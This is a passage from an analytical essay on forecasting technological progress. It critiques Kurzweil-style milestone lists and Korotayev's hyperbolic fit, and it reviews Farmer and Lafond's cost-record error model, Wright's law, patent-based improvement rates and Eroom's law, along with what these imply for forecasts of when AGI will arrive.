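Like trend lines that rise and fall together, the fifteen lists are worth far fewer than fifteen independent observations. Fifteen separate compilers would be decent evidence that one person's taste didn't create the pattern, but these lists overlap. The fifteenth is an average of thirteen of the others, as Modis (2006) complained in *The Singularity Myth*, his review of Kurzweil's book. Modis's own list drew on the twelve he had collected. Boyer gave him events without dates, and Modis added the dates. One list was a biology professor's class assignment. The compilers also describe the same history, so events such as the first mammals and the first humans recur across the lists.

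The lists are sparsest for recent history, the period that matters most for forecasting technology. Eight of the twelve outside lists have nothing after the invention of writing except, in some cases, an entry for the present. According to Modis, only Sagan's list covers the twentieth century, with a single entry.

Sagan's list also shows how much the compiler's choice of scale matters. He compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year, in which a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. His events come almost exactly one per day from the first worms to the early primates, and about one per second from the first Egyptian dynasties to the present, so neither stretch shows any acceleration. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be filling time slots, and treated this as a flaw of the calendar format.

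Modis used time slots too. To merge the lists, he sorted 302 dates into slots that get longer further back in time, each chosen to catch one cluster of events. Each cluster became a canonical milestone. From the origin of the Milky Way to 1950, each milestone in the merged list is on average about 2.15 times closer to the present than the one before. Kurzweil presents the merging as a way of removing noise, but using slots that lengthen into the past also pushes milestones towards even spacing on a logarithmic scale.

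### Even spacing is enough to draw the line

Let T be the number of years from an event to the present, and g the gap to the next event. If the gap is always the same fraction k of T, then

g = kT

log g = log k + log T

The second equation describes a straight line with a slope of 1 on a log-log chart, and Kurzweil's dots lie close to such a line.

A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), shows that a compiler's habits can produce it. Someone who summarises a very long history for today's readers wants to include recent events, and so may use a timeline with marks at 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago. If the compiler spreads events evenly along that timeline, each event is closer to the present than the last by a constant factor r. An event T years ago is followed by one T/r years ago, which makes the gap

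g = T − T/r = (1 − 1/r)T

The gap is proportional to T whatever the value of r.

In a hypothetical world, exactly one important event has happened every ten years for thousands of years. Someone compiling a list of milestones picks events that are each half as long ago as the one before.

| Years before present | Years to next listed event | Gap ÷ years before present | Events left out of the gap |
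|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 3,200 | 0.5 | 319 |
| 3,200 | 1,600 | 0.5 | 159 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 0.5 | 79 |
| 800 | 400 | 0.5 | 39 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.5 | 19 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 9 |

These points form a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's axes. Nothing in this world sped up, but the listed gaps shrink from 3,200 years to 100 because the compiler left out more of the distant past.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber matched 40,000 years of human history to intervals that halve each time and converge on 2040. He then suggested that the pattern might come from how people remember the past and how history books record it, giving each period about as much space as the one before it, which lasted twice as long. A historian in 1525, he wrote, could have noted printing in about 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation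 24 years after that, and concluded that history would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber, who was born in 1963, also admitted that he had a motive for seeing convergence in 2040, because he wanted to be alive for it.

### Three curves through the same dots

Kurzweil describes the milestones as evidence of exponential acceleration, Modis thinks the acceleration has peaked, and the Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev fits a curve that reaches infinity in 2029. All three rely on the same pattern, in which each milestone is roughly half as far from the present as the one before.

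Modis wanted to measure the growth of complexity. He defined a milestone's importance, I, as the complexity it adds, ΔC, multiplied by the time until the next milestone, ΔT. He then assumed that all the milestones are equally important, which gives

ΔC = I / ΔT

Complexity here is the reciprocal of the gap between milestones and is not measured separately. Modis plotted it against each milestone's number in the sequence because recent events crowd together too tightly to fit when plotted against calendar time. In his exponential fit, complexity grows by a factor of about 2.13 per milestone, which restates the average rate at which the gaps shrink.

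Modis preferred a logistic curve, or S-curve, that grew fastest around 1990. Its chi-square, a measure of misfit, was 20.2 with 24 degrees of freedom, against 28.3 with 25 for the exponential. The logistic fits better, but a chi-square close to the degrees of freedom is acceptable, so the data rule out neither curve. Until three milestones before its peak growth, the logistic stays within about 17% of an exponential with the same early growth. The choice therefore depends on the last few milestones. For those of the past century, Modis had too few dates to estimate an error, so he assigned an average one. He later wrote that there are "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously".

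Modis's 2006 review gives a second way to estimate when the peak will come, also by pooling trends. He looked at world population, American oil production and transistor counts, and estimated that each had reached between 3% and 28% of its ceiling when its growth began to look explosive. If milestones are now at that stage, as Kurzweil believes, the slowdown should begin at the fourth milestone after the Internet, around 2020. But the point where growth begins to look explosive, the "knee" of the curve, has no fixed place, and Modis himself dates it for population to both 1950 and the mid-seventeenth century.

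Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, returned to calendar time. He took the merged list, calculated milestones per year as one divided by the gap, and looked for the end date that gave the best fit:

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Here y is milestones per year and t is the calendar year. The curve is a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a particular date, whereas exponential growth never does. *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025) reports an R² of 0.999 for the hyperbola (1 would be a perfect fit) but only 0.28 for an ordinary exponential in calendar time. Korotayev is therefore right to disagree with Kurzweil on this point, at least about a simple exponential.

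The two descriptions are more similar than they look, because when the gaps between milestones shrink exponentially from one to the next, the rate of milestones follows a hyperbola in calendar time. Korotayev's equation puts each milestone about 49% of the way from the previous one to 2029. Modis's exponential fit gives future gaps of 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and the gaps would total only about 25 years even if the series never ended.

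The high R² gives much less support to the date of 2029. Milestone rates on the list differ by a factor of more than 100 million, so an error of a factor of two at one end barely affects the R². Old events hardly constrain the date, because moving it from 2029 to 2100 changes the time between the invention of agriculture and the end date by less than 1%. Recent events do constrain it, but they imply different dates. With Korotayev's constant, the gap between the milestones of 1900 and 1950 alone implies an end date of about 2003, and the gap between 1950 and 1995 implies about 2042. The match with Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is a coincidence.

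Korotayev distrusted these lists until he compared the result with a second one. The physicist Alexander Panov had compiled 20 events independently, using none of Modis's sources. The best fit to Panov's list ends in 2027, though his own method gave 2004. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't come from quirks in Modis's sources, but weaker evidence against the memory explanation, because both men were writing around 2000 and carried their lists up to their own time.

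Korotayev does not expect an explosion of technology in 2029 either. He compares the curve with a formula for world population that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960. The formula reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. Population followed it closely for centuries but began to fall below it in the early 1970s. One version gives 107 billion people for 2025, about thirteen times the real number. Korotayev reads the 2029 date in the same way, as a sign that the old pattern is ending and a long slowdown is replacing it.

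### Drum's extra thirty years

Kevin Drum, a journalist who accepted most of Kurzweil's case for AI, raised a simpler objection in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*. Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. Drum extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about once a week. That trend implied that the Singularity was imminent rather than forty years away.

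Kurzweil replied by email that a log-log plot can't validly be extended into the future, because a logarithmic axis of years before the present has no place for future dates. He said the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. To make a forecast, he said, one should plot the rate of change against ordinary time, as Kurzweil had done elsewhere with the adoption of communication technologies.

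He is right that the axis has no place for today or any later date. But Drum extended the line only to a month before the present, where the axis still works, and the result was already absurd. A better reply would have been to measure from a future date. Korotayev's formula gives a gap of nearly twelve years in 2005, which is far more plausible than a week. But then someone has to choose the date, and the milestones provide little help with that.

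Kurzweil's reply also means the chart can't support a forecast of when the Singularity will come. His date of 2045 came from the price of computing, so removing all fifteen lists wouldn't change the date.

### Telling acceleration from memory

New milestones could in principle help decide between the exponential and the logistic. In the twenty-year update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis says that the exponential predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. The logistic predicted the next one around 2033, and Modis (2022) expected another in about 2078. But Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, already counts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet, which is too late for the exponential's 2008 date and too early for the logistic's 2033 date. Using a new list of 14 human milestones, Modis now expects the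 next one around 2050–2052.

Modis first put the peak at 1990, but in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) he writes that complexity may be at its peak now and that the rise in novelty "may soon begin slowing". If the compiler's viewpoint shapes the curve, one would expect the peak to stay close to the date of writing, though new events and changes of method could also move it. Forecasts of this kind need a panel to agree beforehand on what will count as a milestone.

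Lists written in earlier centuries would better test whether the pattern comes from history or from memory. If Korotayev's curve describes history, milestones of equal importance should fall at roughly 997, 1513, 1771 and 1900, with the remaining time to 2029 halving at each step. A historian writing in 1900 should have found nothing that important between 1771 and 1900. If memory produces the pattern, the same historian's list should be crowded with nineteenth-century events and converge on 1900. Schmidhuber illustrates the idea with an invented historian of 1525, but the test needs real lists.

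Researchers could also avoid relying on memory by fixing a rule in advance, such as counting every technology that reached a quarter of a population, and searching each century equally hard. Measured quantities, such as population, are better still. The population record shows that growth sped up over many centuries, and the blog post on the compiler's habits suggests that a larger population alone could have produced more breakthroughs per century. So some of the acceleration in human history is probably real. To estimate from it when AGI will arrive, a forecaster would still need to know how many milestones away AGI is, and the lists don't provide that number.

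## Cost records for 66 technologies and the forecast errors they predict

Lists of milestones are hard to forecast from because someone has to decide what counts as a milestone. Cost records mostly avoid this problem. A tonne of ammonia, for example, was the same product in 1960 and 1970, and its price doesn't depend on what a historian remembers. The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, hosts such records in its Performance Curve Database. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues built the database from research articles, government reports and market research, as they describe in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013).

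Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from this database and asked how far off a forecaster would have been by simply extending each trend. Their study is probably the most careful use of pooled trends in this field, because it pools forecast errors but allows each technology its own rate of improvement. They made no forecast of AI, so their results can't directly change an estimate of when advanced AI will arrive. They do provide a way to calculate how wide the error band around an extrapolated trend should be, and a large test of whether that width is right.

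### Why a bad year stays in the forecast

Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t. Farmer and Lafond model it as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the improvement rate and n(t) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K, the volatility. Without the shocks, cost would fall by the same percentage every year, which is the generalised Moore's law.

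If you fit a line to the data, a bad year is a temporary departure, and the next observation should fall back towards the line. In a random walk, the shock is permanent, and every later year starts from the new level. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest cost rather than the trend line, and adds the estimated μ for each year ahead. Farmer and Lafond found that this gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

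The forecast can go wrong in two ways. The forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes, and that estimate has a variance of K²/m. Over t years the mistake grows t times larger, which adds K²t²/m to the variance of the forecast. New shocks add K² a year, or K²t in total. The first error comes from past data and the second from future events, so they are independent and their variances add up:

error variance = K²(t + t²/m)

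The two terms are equal when t = m. If a forecast is based on five yearly changes and looks more than five years ahead, a misjudged slope therefore adds more to the expected error than later shocks do.

To compare unlike technologies, Farmer and Lafond divide each forecast error by K√(t + t²/m). If the model is right, the rescaled errors follow the same distribution whatever the technology's rate, its volatility or the length of the forecast. This is a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal one because K is also an estimate. A ten-year forecast for American milk that misses by 7% and one for computer memory that misses by a factor of four are equally bad, because each is off by one standard error. Milk records can therefore help test a forecast for chips, even though they contain no information about how fast chips improve.

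### Memory chips and DNA sequencing ten years ahead

DRAM has an improvement rate of −0.45 and a volatility of 0.38, estimated from 36 yearly changes. Over ten years the logarithm of its cost should fall by 4.5, so the median forecast is a cost e^4.5, or 90, times lower. The error variance is 0.38² × (10 + 100/36), or about 1.85. The standard error is the square root of this, 1.36, which corresponds to a factor of e^1.36, or about 3.9, in cost. The range within one standard error of the median is therefore a 23-fold to 350-fold fall.

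The same calculation gives very different bands for other records in Farmer and Lafond's table. All of these bands would be wider if they included a correction for runs of good and bad years.

| Technology | Improvement rate | Volatility | Yearly changes | Median fall in cost over ten years | One standard error, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, US | −0.02 | 0.02 | 78 | 1.2-fold | 1.07 |
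| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 33 | 2.7-fold | 1.7 |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.38 | 36 | 90-fold | 3.9 |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 12 | 4,400-fold | 35 |

For DNA sequencing, the forecast fall in cost ranges from 130-fold to 155,000-fold within one standard error. Almost half of the forecast variance comes from the short record, because twelve yearly changes this erratic are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Partial pooling with the earlier illustrative group would reduce the median forecast from a 4,400-fold fall to about a 57-fold fall.

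The fall in sequencing costs did slow down. A rate of −0.84 sustained for 18 years would make genomes more than three million times cheaper, but according to Kurzweil's 2024 book, the price fell only about 33,000-fold after 2005. Most of the shortfall must have come after the thirteen years of data that Farmer and Lafond used, which start in 2001. The central forecast was far off. Someone who looked only at the straight line on the chart would have had no warning of this, but the band was wide enough to include a miss of this size.

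In the table, technologies that improve faster are less predictable. Farmer and Lafond fit a straight line to the 53 improving technologies, with volatility equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the speed of improvement, and the line accounts for most of the variation (R² = 0.87). On this line, a technology whose cost halves every year would have a volatility of about 0.55. They knew of no prior reason to expect the pattern, but suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement may amplify every disturbance. This matters for AI, whose measured progress is fast, because a steep trend line can look compelling but usually has a wider error band.

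### 8,212 forecasts made from the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting. They used five successive yearly changes in a record to forecast the cost in every remaining year, checked each forecast, then moved forward one year and repeated this. With a five-year window, the 53 records allow 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 are for no more than 20 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond chose five changes, which is very few, because it let them make many forecasts. The estimated slope depends only on the first and last costs in the window.

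Errors grew with the length of the forecast in the way the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. The likely culprit is that good and bad years come in runs. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting each shock carry over in part into the next year:

n(t) = v(t) + θv(t − 1)

where the v's are independent. They found that θ = 0.63 matched the observed errors, and with that value the rescaled errors agreed with the predicted distribution. It implies a correlation of about 0.45 between one year's change and the next. The correction raises DRAM's ten-year standard error from a factor of about 4 to about 6, and DNA sequencing's from 35 to over 100.

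The good fit is not a fully independent test of the model, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ to match these same errors. Still, one value had to fit the errors at twenty different horizons, and it might easily have failed. A more serious problem is that estimating θ directly from the individual records gives an average of only about 0.25, and the model fails their test with that value. They say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified. The higher value they chose may be making up for something else, such as improvement rates that drift over time.

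θ is also the only number in their solar forecast that comes from other technologies. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond put the chance that they would cost at least as much in 2030 at roughly 5%. Setting θ to zero makes it about 1%. So the whole numerical contribution of the pooled data was to make an unwelcome outcome about four times as likely. The other contribution was confidence that the band deserved to be believed, since the same method had worked on chemicals, chips and beer.

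It is harder to say how much confidence to place in a forecast for a fast-improving technology. Long records allow many more hindcasts than short ones, and American milk alone supplies 2,701 of the 8,212. DNA sequencing and the four kinds of computer hardware, the only technologies in the table that improved by more than about 12% a year, together supply 1,185, or one in seven. DNA sequencing accounts for 28 of these, none looking further than seven years ahead, so its ten-year error band is based almost entirely on other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight doesn't change the results in any important way. That check addresses milk's large share of the hindcasts, but the fast group is still small.

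Forecast errors shrank as the window of past data grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, much as they would if a technology's rate of progress stayed roughly constant. Forecasts far ahead tended to be too optimistic, with progress a little slower than predicted. This tendency was not statistically significant for forecasts up to eleven years ahead, and there were fewer records for judging longer ones.

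### What 13 missing technologies would change

Farmer and Lafond say that the main criterion for including a record in this database was availability, and Nagy and colleagues accepted any product with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data in a constant unit. This is much better than choosing records for their impressive charts, as a futurist might, but it doesn't make the sample representative. It excludes a product abandoned after six years, for example. Nagy and colleagues observe that annual production rarely fell much for any product in their collection, as one would expect if the sample consisted of survivors.

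The mix of technologies is also peculiar, because 39 of the 53 that Farmer and Lafond kept are chemicals or metals that they class as chemicals. Many of the cost series for those 39 come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they stop just before the 1973 oil shock made petrochemical feedstocks much more expensive.

The analysis deliberately excludes 13 technologies whose improvement was not statistically significant at the 10% level, including crude oil, petrol, corn, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. The remaining 53 have an average improvement rate, or slope, of about −0.11. The excluded 13 average close to zero, so including them would bring the overall average roughly a fifth closer to zero. The five fast technologies also account for much of the −0.11 average, and the median is about −0.07.

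The effect on the error bars is less obvious. Leaving out a technology whose cost jumps about with no clear trend, as corn's does, may do little harm, because its high volatility makes the band around it wide and its rescaled errors need not be unusual. Leaving out reversals is a bigger problem. Farmer and Lafond applied their significance test to each complete record, which a forecaster partway through could not have seen. A technology that got cheaper for ten years and more expensive for the next ten would probably fail the test, and the hindcasts would lose some of their worst misses with it. So the exclusion certainly overstates how fast costs typically fall, and it may also make the error bars too narrow, though that effect is probably smaller.

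It also helps produce the neat relation between speed and volatility. A technology passes the test only if its improvement is large compared with its volatility. Corn, with a rate of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.17, fails. Including technologies like corn, whose costs change slowly and erratically, would have made the fit worse.

Farmer and Lafond tested whether their results depended on the choice of technologies. They drew a random half of the 53 technologies 10,000 times, and forecast errors grew in the same pattern. They also extended the maximum horizon from 20 years to 73, with little effect. These are good tests of whether a few odd records drive the result, but they can't measure the effect of excluding technologies that didn't improve, because every random half comes from the list of those that did.

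### Moore's law and Wright's law forecast almost equally well

Extrapolating against time assumes that progress depends on the passage of time. The main alternative, Wright's law, holds that costs fall because people make more of something. It is named after the engineer Theodore Wright, who noticed in 1936 that the cost of aeroplanes fell by a fixed proportion with every doubling of the total number built.

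Nagy and colleagues compared these two laws with four other formulas on 62 technologies, again by hindcasting. One formula used only annual production, to capture economies of scale. Another was Wright's law with a one-year lag, and the other two each combined two explanations. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison. When records are short and noisy, an extra parameter tends to fit the noise.

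Predictability differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws. Nagy and colleagues found exponential improvement in beer and offshore gas pipelines, though it was slower than in information technology. Bill Gates had called such improvement rare and said that information technology had spoiled people.

The near tie has a simple explanation, which the researcher Devendra Sahal gave in 1979. Suppose that cost falls as e^(−at) while cumulative production x grows as e^(gt). Then t = (ln x)/g, and substituting this into the first expression gives

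cost ∝ x^(−a/g)

which is Wright's law. If cost falls at a rate of 0.10 and cumulative production grows at 0.30, the exponent is −1/3, and each doubling of production cuts the cost by about 21%. Nagy and colleagues found that production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case. Data of this sort can't reveal whether time or production is doing the work.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues extended the error formula to Wright's law and tested it on 51 products. They showed that Wright's law and Moore's law have the same expected error when production grows at a constant rate. Wright's law can forecast better when production growth fluctuates, because the fluctuations make it easier to measure how cost responds to production. The tests also favored Wright's law by using the true figures for future production, which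 a real forecaster would have to predict.

The Second World War came close to an experiment because governments ordered weapons in quantities that grew faster than exponentially, with little regard to price. Lafond and colleagues studied that period and attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to production and half to the passage of time, according to Baumgärtner (2025) in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*.

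AI forecasts have the same ambiguity. A trend in AI performance over time may be a trend in performance against the computing power and money that developers put in, both of which have grown very fast. As long as these inputs grow at a steady rate, the two descriptions give the same forecast. If spending levels off, the forecasts will differ, and data from the years of steady growth will be a poor guide to how much.

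### Models against experts

The usual alternative to extrapolation is to ask experts. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies. They compared actual costs in 2019 with past expert forecasts and with forecasts generated from Moore's and Wright's laws as if at past dates. The models' ranges included the actual cost more often, and their medians were closer to it. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

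Both approaches underestimated progress in almost all six technologies. Farmer and Lafond's long forecasts were slightly optimistic, and the two findings are hard to reconcile. One possible explanation is that clean energy had an unusually good decade. The six technologies share suppliers, subsidies and investors, so luck would affect them all in the same way. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* cautions that it covers one period and correlated technologies. Because of that correlation, several underestimates may provide little more evidence than one.

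Experts have also underestimated costs. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. The case for the models therefore rests on their record of past errors, rather than on which way they tend to err. That record can be used to set the width of the forecast range, and few experts have one.

### How easily such tests go wrong

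Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024), in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, argue that many forecasters in this field skip the testing. Most of their examples concern the adoption of solar and wind power, but one concerns costs. In 2019 a team used a two-stage model of lithium-ion batteries, which treated the prices of lithium, cobalt and nickel separately from manufacturing, to forecast that battery packs with nickel, manganese and cobalt would cost $170 to $201 per kilowatt-hour in 2023. The actual cost was $146. The team had taken its metal prices from a small part of the historical record, and cobalt then became much cheaper. The forecast was too high even though the model's detail made it look more realistic than a plain trend. According to the paper, American government forecasters still use this approach to project prices decades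 ahead.

Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend splitting the data into three parts. A modeller estimates parameters on the first part, chooses between models on the second, and finally tests the chosen model once on the third. A second attempt on the third part doesn't count as a test, because the modeller has already learned from it. If the data are too scarce for this, they say, it is better to admit that no conclusion is possible.

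Farmer is a co-author, so it is fair to hold his earlier study to the same standard. It does far better than most, since its forecasts use only earlier data from each record. But it doesn't fully meet the standard, because the choice of 53 technologies and the value of θ both drew on the full data set, leaving Farmer and Lafond no untouched sample for a final check. A new set of cost records, chosen without regard to their trends, would provide one.

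Baumgärtner reports that nobody has yet identified a particular technology or date at which costs departed from these laws by a statistically significant amount, and that models which assumed a floor under solar costs kept forecasting prices that were too high. He still expects onshore wind costs to approach a floor soon, based on an analysis of the technology's components. A forecaster who knows something specific about a technology should be willing to use that knowledge to override the pooled forecast.

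Cost forecasts also depend on how one divides up a technology. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the machines that make hydrogen from water, shows that reasonable modellers can assume the same improvement per doubling and still get materially different cost forecasts. The results depend on whether they count experience in one country or with one design towards the others, and on which parts of a plant's cost they expect to fall with experience. Pooling involves such choices even within a single industry.

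### From a falling cost to an AI date

A forecaster applying the method to AI first needs a unit that stays the same. Electricity has the kilowatt-hour, though Farmer and Lafond point out that making power cleaner and safer has added to its cost over the years. Television sets are harder to compare over time, because a set from 1990 is hardly the same product as one from 1970. Scores on an AI test are an even less suitable unit, because they can't rise above 100% and ten points near the top may represent much more progress than ten in the middle. The price of getting an AI system to reach a fixed score on a fixed test is closer to what the method requires, and would be a reasonable candidate for the random walk model.

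A price of that kind exists only once some system can reach the score. The cost record for DNA sequencing begins in 2001, when laboratories already knew how to sequence a human genome. Before anyone could do it, the cost was undefined rather than very high. Cost records describe how technologies become cheaper after they become possible, while a forecast of AGI is mostly about when it will become possible.

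The same gap limits a newer method for technologies with no cost record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes how researchers ask experts to rate a design's complexity and how much each installation needs customising, then assign the design the improvement rates of past technologies with similar ratings. When tested on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. This is a sensible way to choose a reference class because the rated features have a demonstrated link to the improvement rate. The method works for geothermal plants because engineers can describe them part by part, which nobody can yet do for AGI.

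The error formula carries over to AI better, provided the measure of AI has a constant unit and a stated target. Farmer and Lafond calculate when solar modules would undercut an imaginary rival that starts at a third of their price and never gets cheaper, and the median answer is 11 years. The same calculation works for AI. If a measure of AI has improved at a rate of 0.5 a year over five yearly changes, and the target is 30 times today's level, the median forecast is that AI reaches it in 6.8 years. Other technologies affect only the range around that number. On the fitted line for costs, a rate of 0.5 corresponds to a volatility of 0.4, which gives a one-standard-error range of about 4.5 to 12 years. With θ at 0.63, the range widens to roughly 4 to 15 years.

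A range that wide reflects the uncertainty better than a single year does, but it depends on AI behaving like the technologies in the table. The fastest of them, DNA sequencing, has only 13 years of data, and a measure of AI that improved faster would fall outside what Farmer and Lafond tested. Their model also gives each technology a constant underlying rate of improvement. If AI systems take over much of AI research, that rate could rise, and the forecast errors for milk, methanol and memory chips would be a poor guide to the error in an AI forecast.

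Better evidence may come from Farmer and Lafond's group at INET Oxford. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together the group's decade of work on cost records. The group now studies how quickly AI tools spread and how their capabilities improve, and it plans to publish the data through Our World in Data. Records of AI, kept in constant units for long enough to hindcast, would show whether forecast errors for AI fall on the same curve as those for other technologies.

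## Improvement rates across the patent system, and the slow technologies that trend lists omit

Long cost records exist mainly for products that stayed on the market. Patent records cover much more, including failed inventions, because inventors apply before anyone knows whether an invention will succeed. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) sorted about 97% of the US patents granted between 1976 and mid-2015 into 1,757 technology domains and used the patents to estimate how fast each domain improves. They found that most improve slowly.

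### From citations to an improvement rate

A domain here means a set of inventions that serve the same function and use the same body of knowledge. Examiners file each patent under both an American and an international classification, so Singh and colleagues looked for pairs of classes, one from each system, that share many patents. The two classes for combustion engines share 20,575 patents and form a domain. The classes for image projectors and electrical switchboards share two patents, fewer than the roughly nine expected by chance, so they don't form one. Singh and colleagues also dropped any domain with fewer than 100 patents.

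The next step measures how central each patent is in the citation network. Citations form chains from old inventions to new ones, and a patent is central if many chains pass through it. Older patents and some fields collect more citations for reasons unrelated to progress. To correct for this, the researchers compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in 1,000 shuffled versions of the network, where it kept the number and age of its citations but linked to different patents. They then ranked patents from the same year on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the ranks within each domain.

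Central technologies tend to improve faster, possibly because they can borrow more advances from other fields. To turn centrality into a rate, the researchers fitted

k = e^(a + bX)

where X is a domain's average centrality and k is its improvement rate, here the yearly rise in the logarithm of performance. They fitted a and b to 30 technologies with measured performance. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, published the data, in which an increase of 0.1 in centrality nearly doubles the predicted rate. They chose the predictor by fitting the equation to a random half of the 30 technologies, predicting the rates of the other half, and repeating this many times. Centrality explains 64% of the variation in improvement rates, according to Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement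 rates by mining patent data*.

That leaves room for large errors in individual cases.

| Technology | Measured rate per year | Rate predicted from patents |
|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunications | 65% | 38% |
| Integrated circuits | 36% | 44% |
| Electronic computation | 33% | 102% |
| Genome sequencing | 29% | 12% |
| Aircraft | 12% | 6% |
| Solar panels | 9.5% | 16% |
| Hybrid corn | 1.2% | 4.8% |

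Of the 30 predictions, 21 are within a factor of two of the measured rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish slowly improving technologies, such as candles, from fast ones, such as computer chips, but far too rough to forecast any one technology ten years ahead.

### Most technologies are slow

The average rate across the 1,757 domains is 19.2% a year, but a few very fast domains pull it up. More than 60% of domains improve by less than 12.5% a year and 82.7% by less than 25%. On this logarithmic scale, performance becomes about 3.5 times better in ten years at 12.5% a year, and 38 times better at 36.5%, the rate Singh and colleagues use for integrated circuits.

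Only 201 domains, about 11%, improve faster than integrated circuits. Of ten domains picked at random, about one would be in this group, and the chance that all ten would be is less than one in two billion. A chart of ten technologies that all keep pace with Moore's law therefore shows only how its compiler chose them.

The slowest domain is mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, at 1.9% a year. Candles, coat hangers, hammocks and storm drains are also near the bottom. The 20 fastest are all related to software, with client-server applications first at 228.8%. Singh and colleagues suggest that software improves quickly because programmers build it from modules they can change separately, whereas in many other technologies changing one part forces changes to others.

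Most technologies improve slowly if hammocks and semiconductors count equally, but inventors have put a disproportionate share of their work into fast fields. Of the 50 domains with the most patents, 19 improve faster than integrated circuits, and those 19 alone contain about 19% of all patents.

The reference class also matters a great deal for AI. In computers and communications, 106 of 174 domains (61%) improve faster than integrated circuits, compared with only about 6% of domains outside that category. AI clearly belongs in the first group, so the slow improvement of candles and coat hangers is little reason to expect slow progress in AI. It does cast doubt on forecasts of fast AI progress that are based on the speed of technology in general.

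### What the patent estimates still miss

Near-complete coverage reduces survivorship bias because the researchers didn't pick domains for their impressive curves. However, researchers chose the 30 technologies behind the equation because those technologies had long, credible performance records. Of the 30, 12 (40%) improved by more than 25% a year, compared with an estimated 17% of all 1,757 domains. The 40% is based on measured rates and the 17% on predicted ones, but using predicted rates for both still gives 33% against 17%. Choosing technologies with good data seems to have about doubled the share of fast ones.

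None of the 30 technologies in the training set is software. The equation's result that software improves fastest therefore depends on a relationship that the researchers observed in engines, scanners, batteries and chips. The highest measured rate in the training set was 65%, so the estimate of 228.8% for client-server software is far outside the data. Taken literally, it would make that software about nine billion times better every decade, and Singh and colleagues don't give a unit in which that could be true. For electronic computation, the closest technology in the training set, the equation predicts three times the measured rate. Software may well belong at the top of the ranking, but the figures for it are not believable as growth rates.

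The top of the ranking also changes with the method. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, which covers the version published in 2021, lists a different kind of software as the fastest domain: systems for exchanging information across several channels, at 216% a year. But in both versions, more than 80% of technologies improve by less than 25% a year.

Another limitation is that the equation gives every domain a positive rate, including any that became worse or more expensive, because an exponential is always positive. The researchers also measured the training technologies by their record-breaking results, and records can only go up. Patents don't cover technologies that firms keep secret, and the 100-patent minimum removes young fields along with abandoned ones. The estimates are good evidence that fast improvement is unusual, but we can't use them to estimate how often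 technologies get worse or more expensive.

### Sequencing got cheaper while drugs got more expensive

Even within one field, the choice of measure can reverse the trend. Futurists who include biotechnology in their lists usually choose DNA sequencing, as Kurzweil did. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $3 billion for the first one to about $1,000 by 2016, according to *Managing risks in drug discovery*. A trend line for new medicines would have shown a steep decline rather than an improvement.

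Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold, or by half every nine years. Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend "Eroom's law" in 2012, spelling "Moore" backwards. Over the same period, sequencing, chemical screening and computer-aided drug design became cheaper or far more powerful.

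Scannell's later essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, traces the decline mainly to the industry's past successes. A good drug becomes cheap when its patent expires, and any new drug for the same disease has to compete with it. Generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. Research money therefore moves towards diseases that have resisted treatment, such as advanced Alzheimer's. The main obstacle there is that laboratory tests are poor at predicting what will help patients, and testing a hundred times as many compounds does little good if the test picks the wrong ones. Cheaper sequencing doesn't remove that obstacle, because it speeds up a different step.

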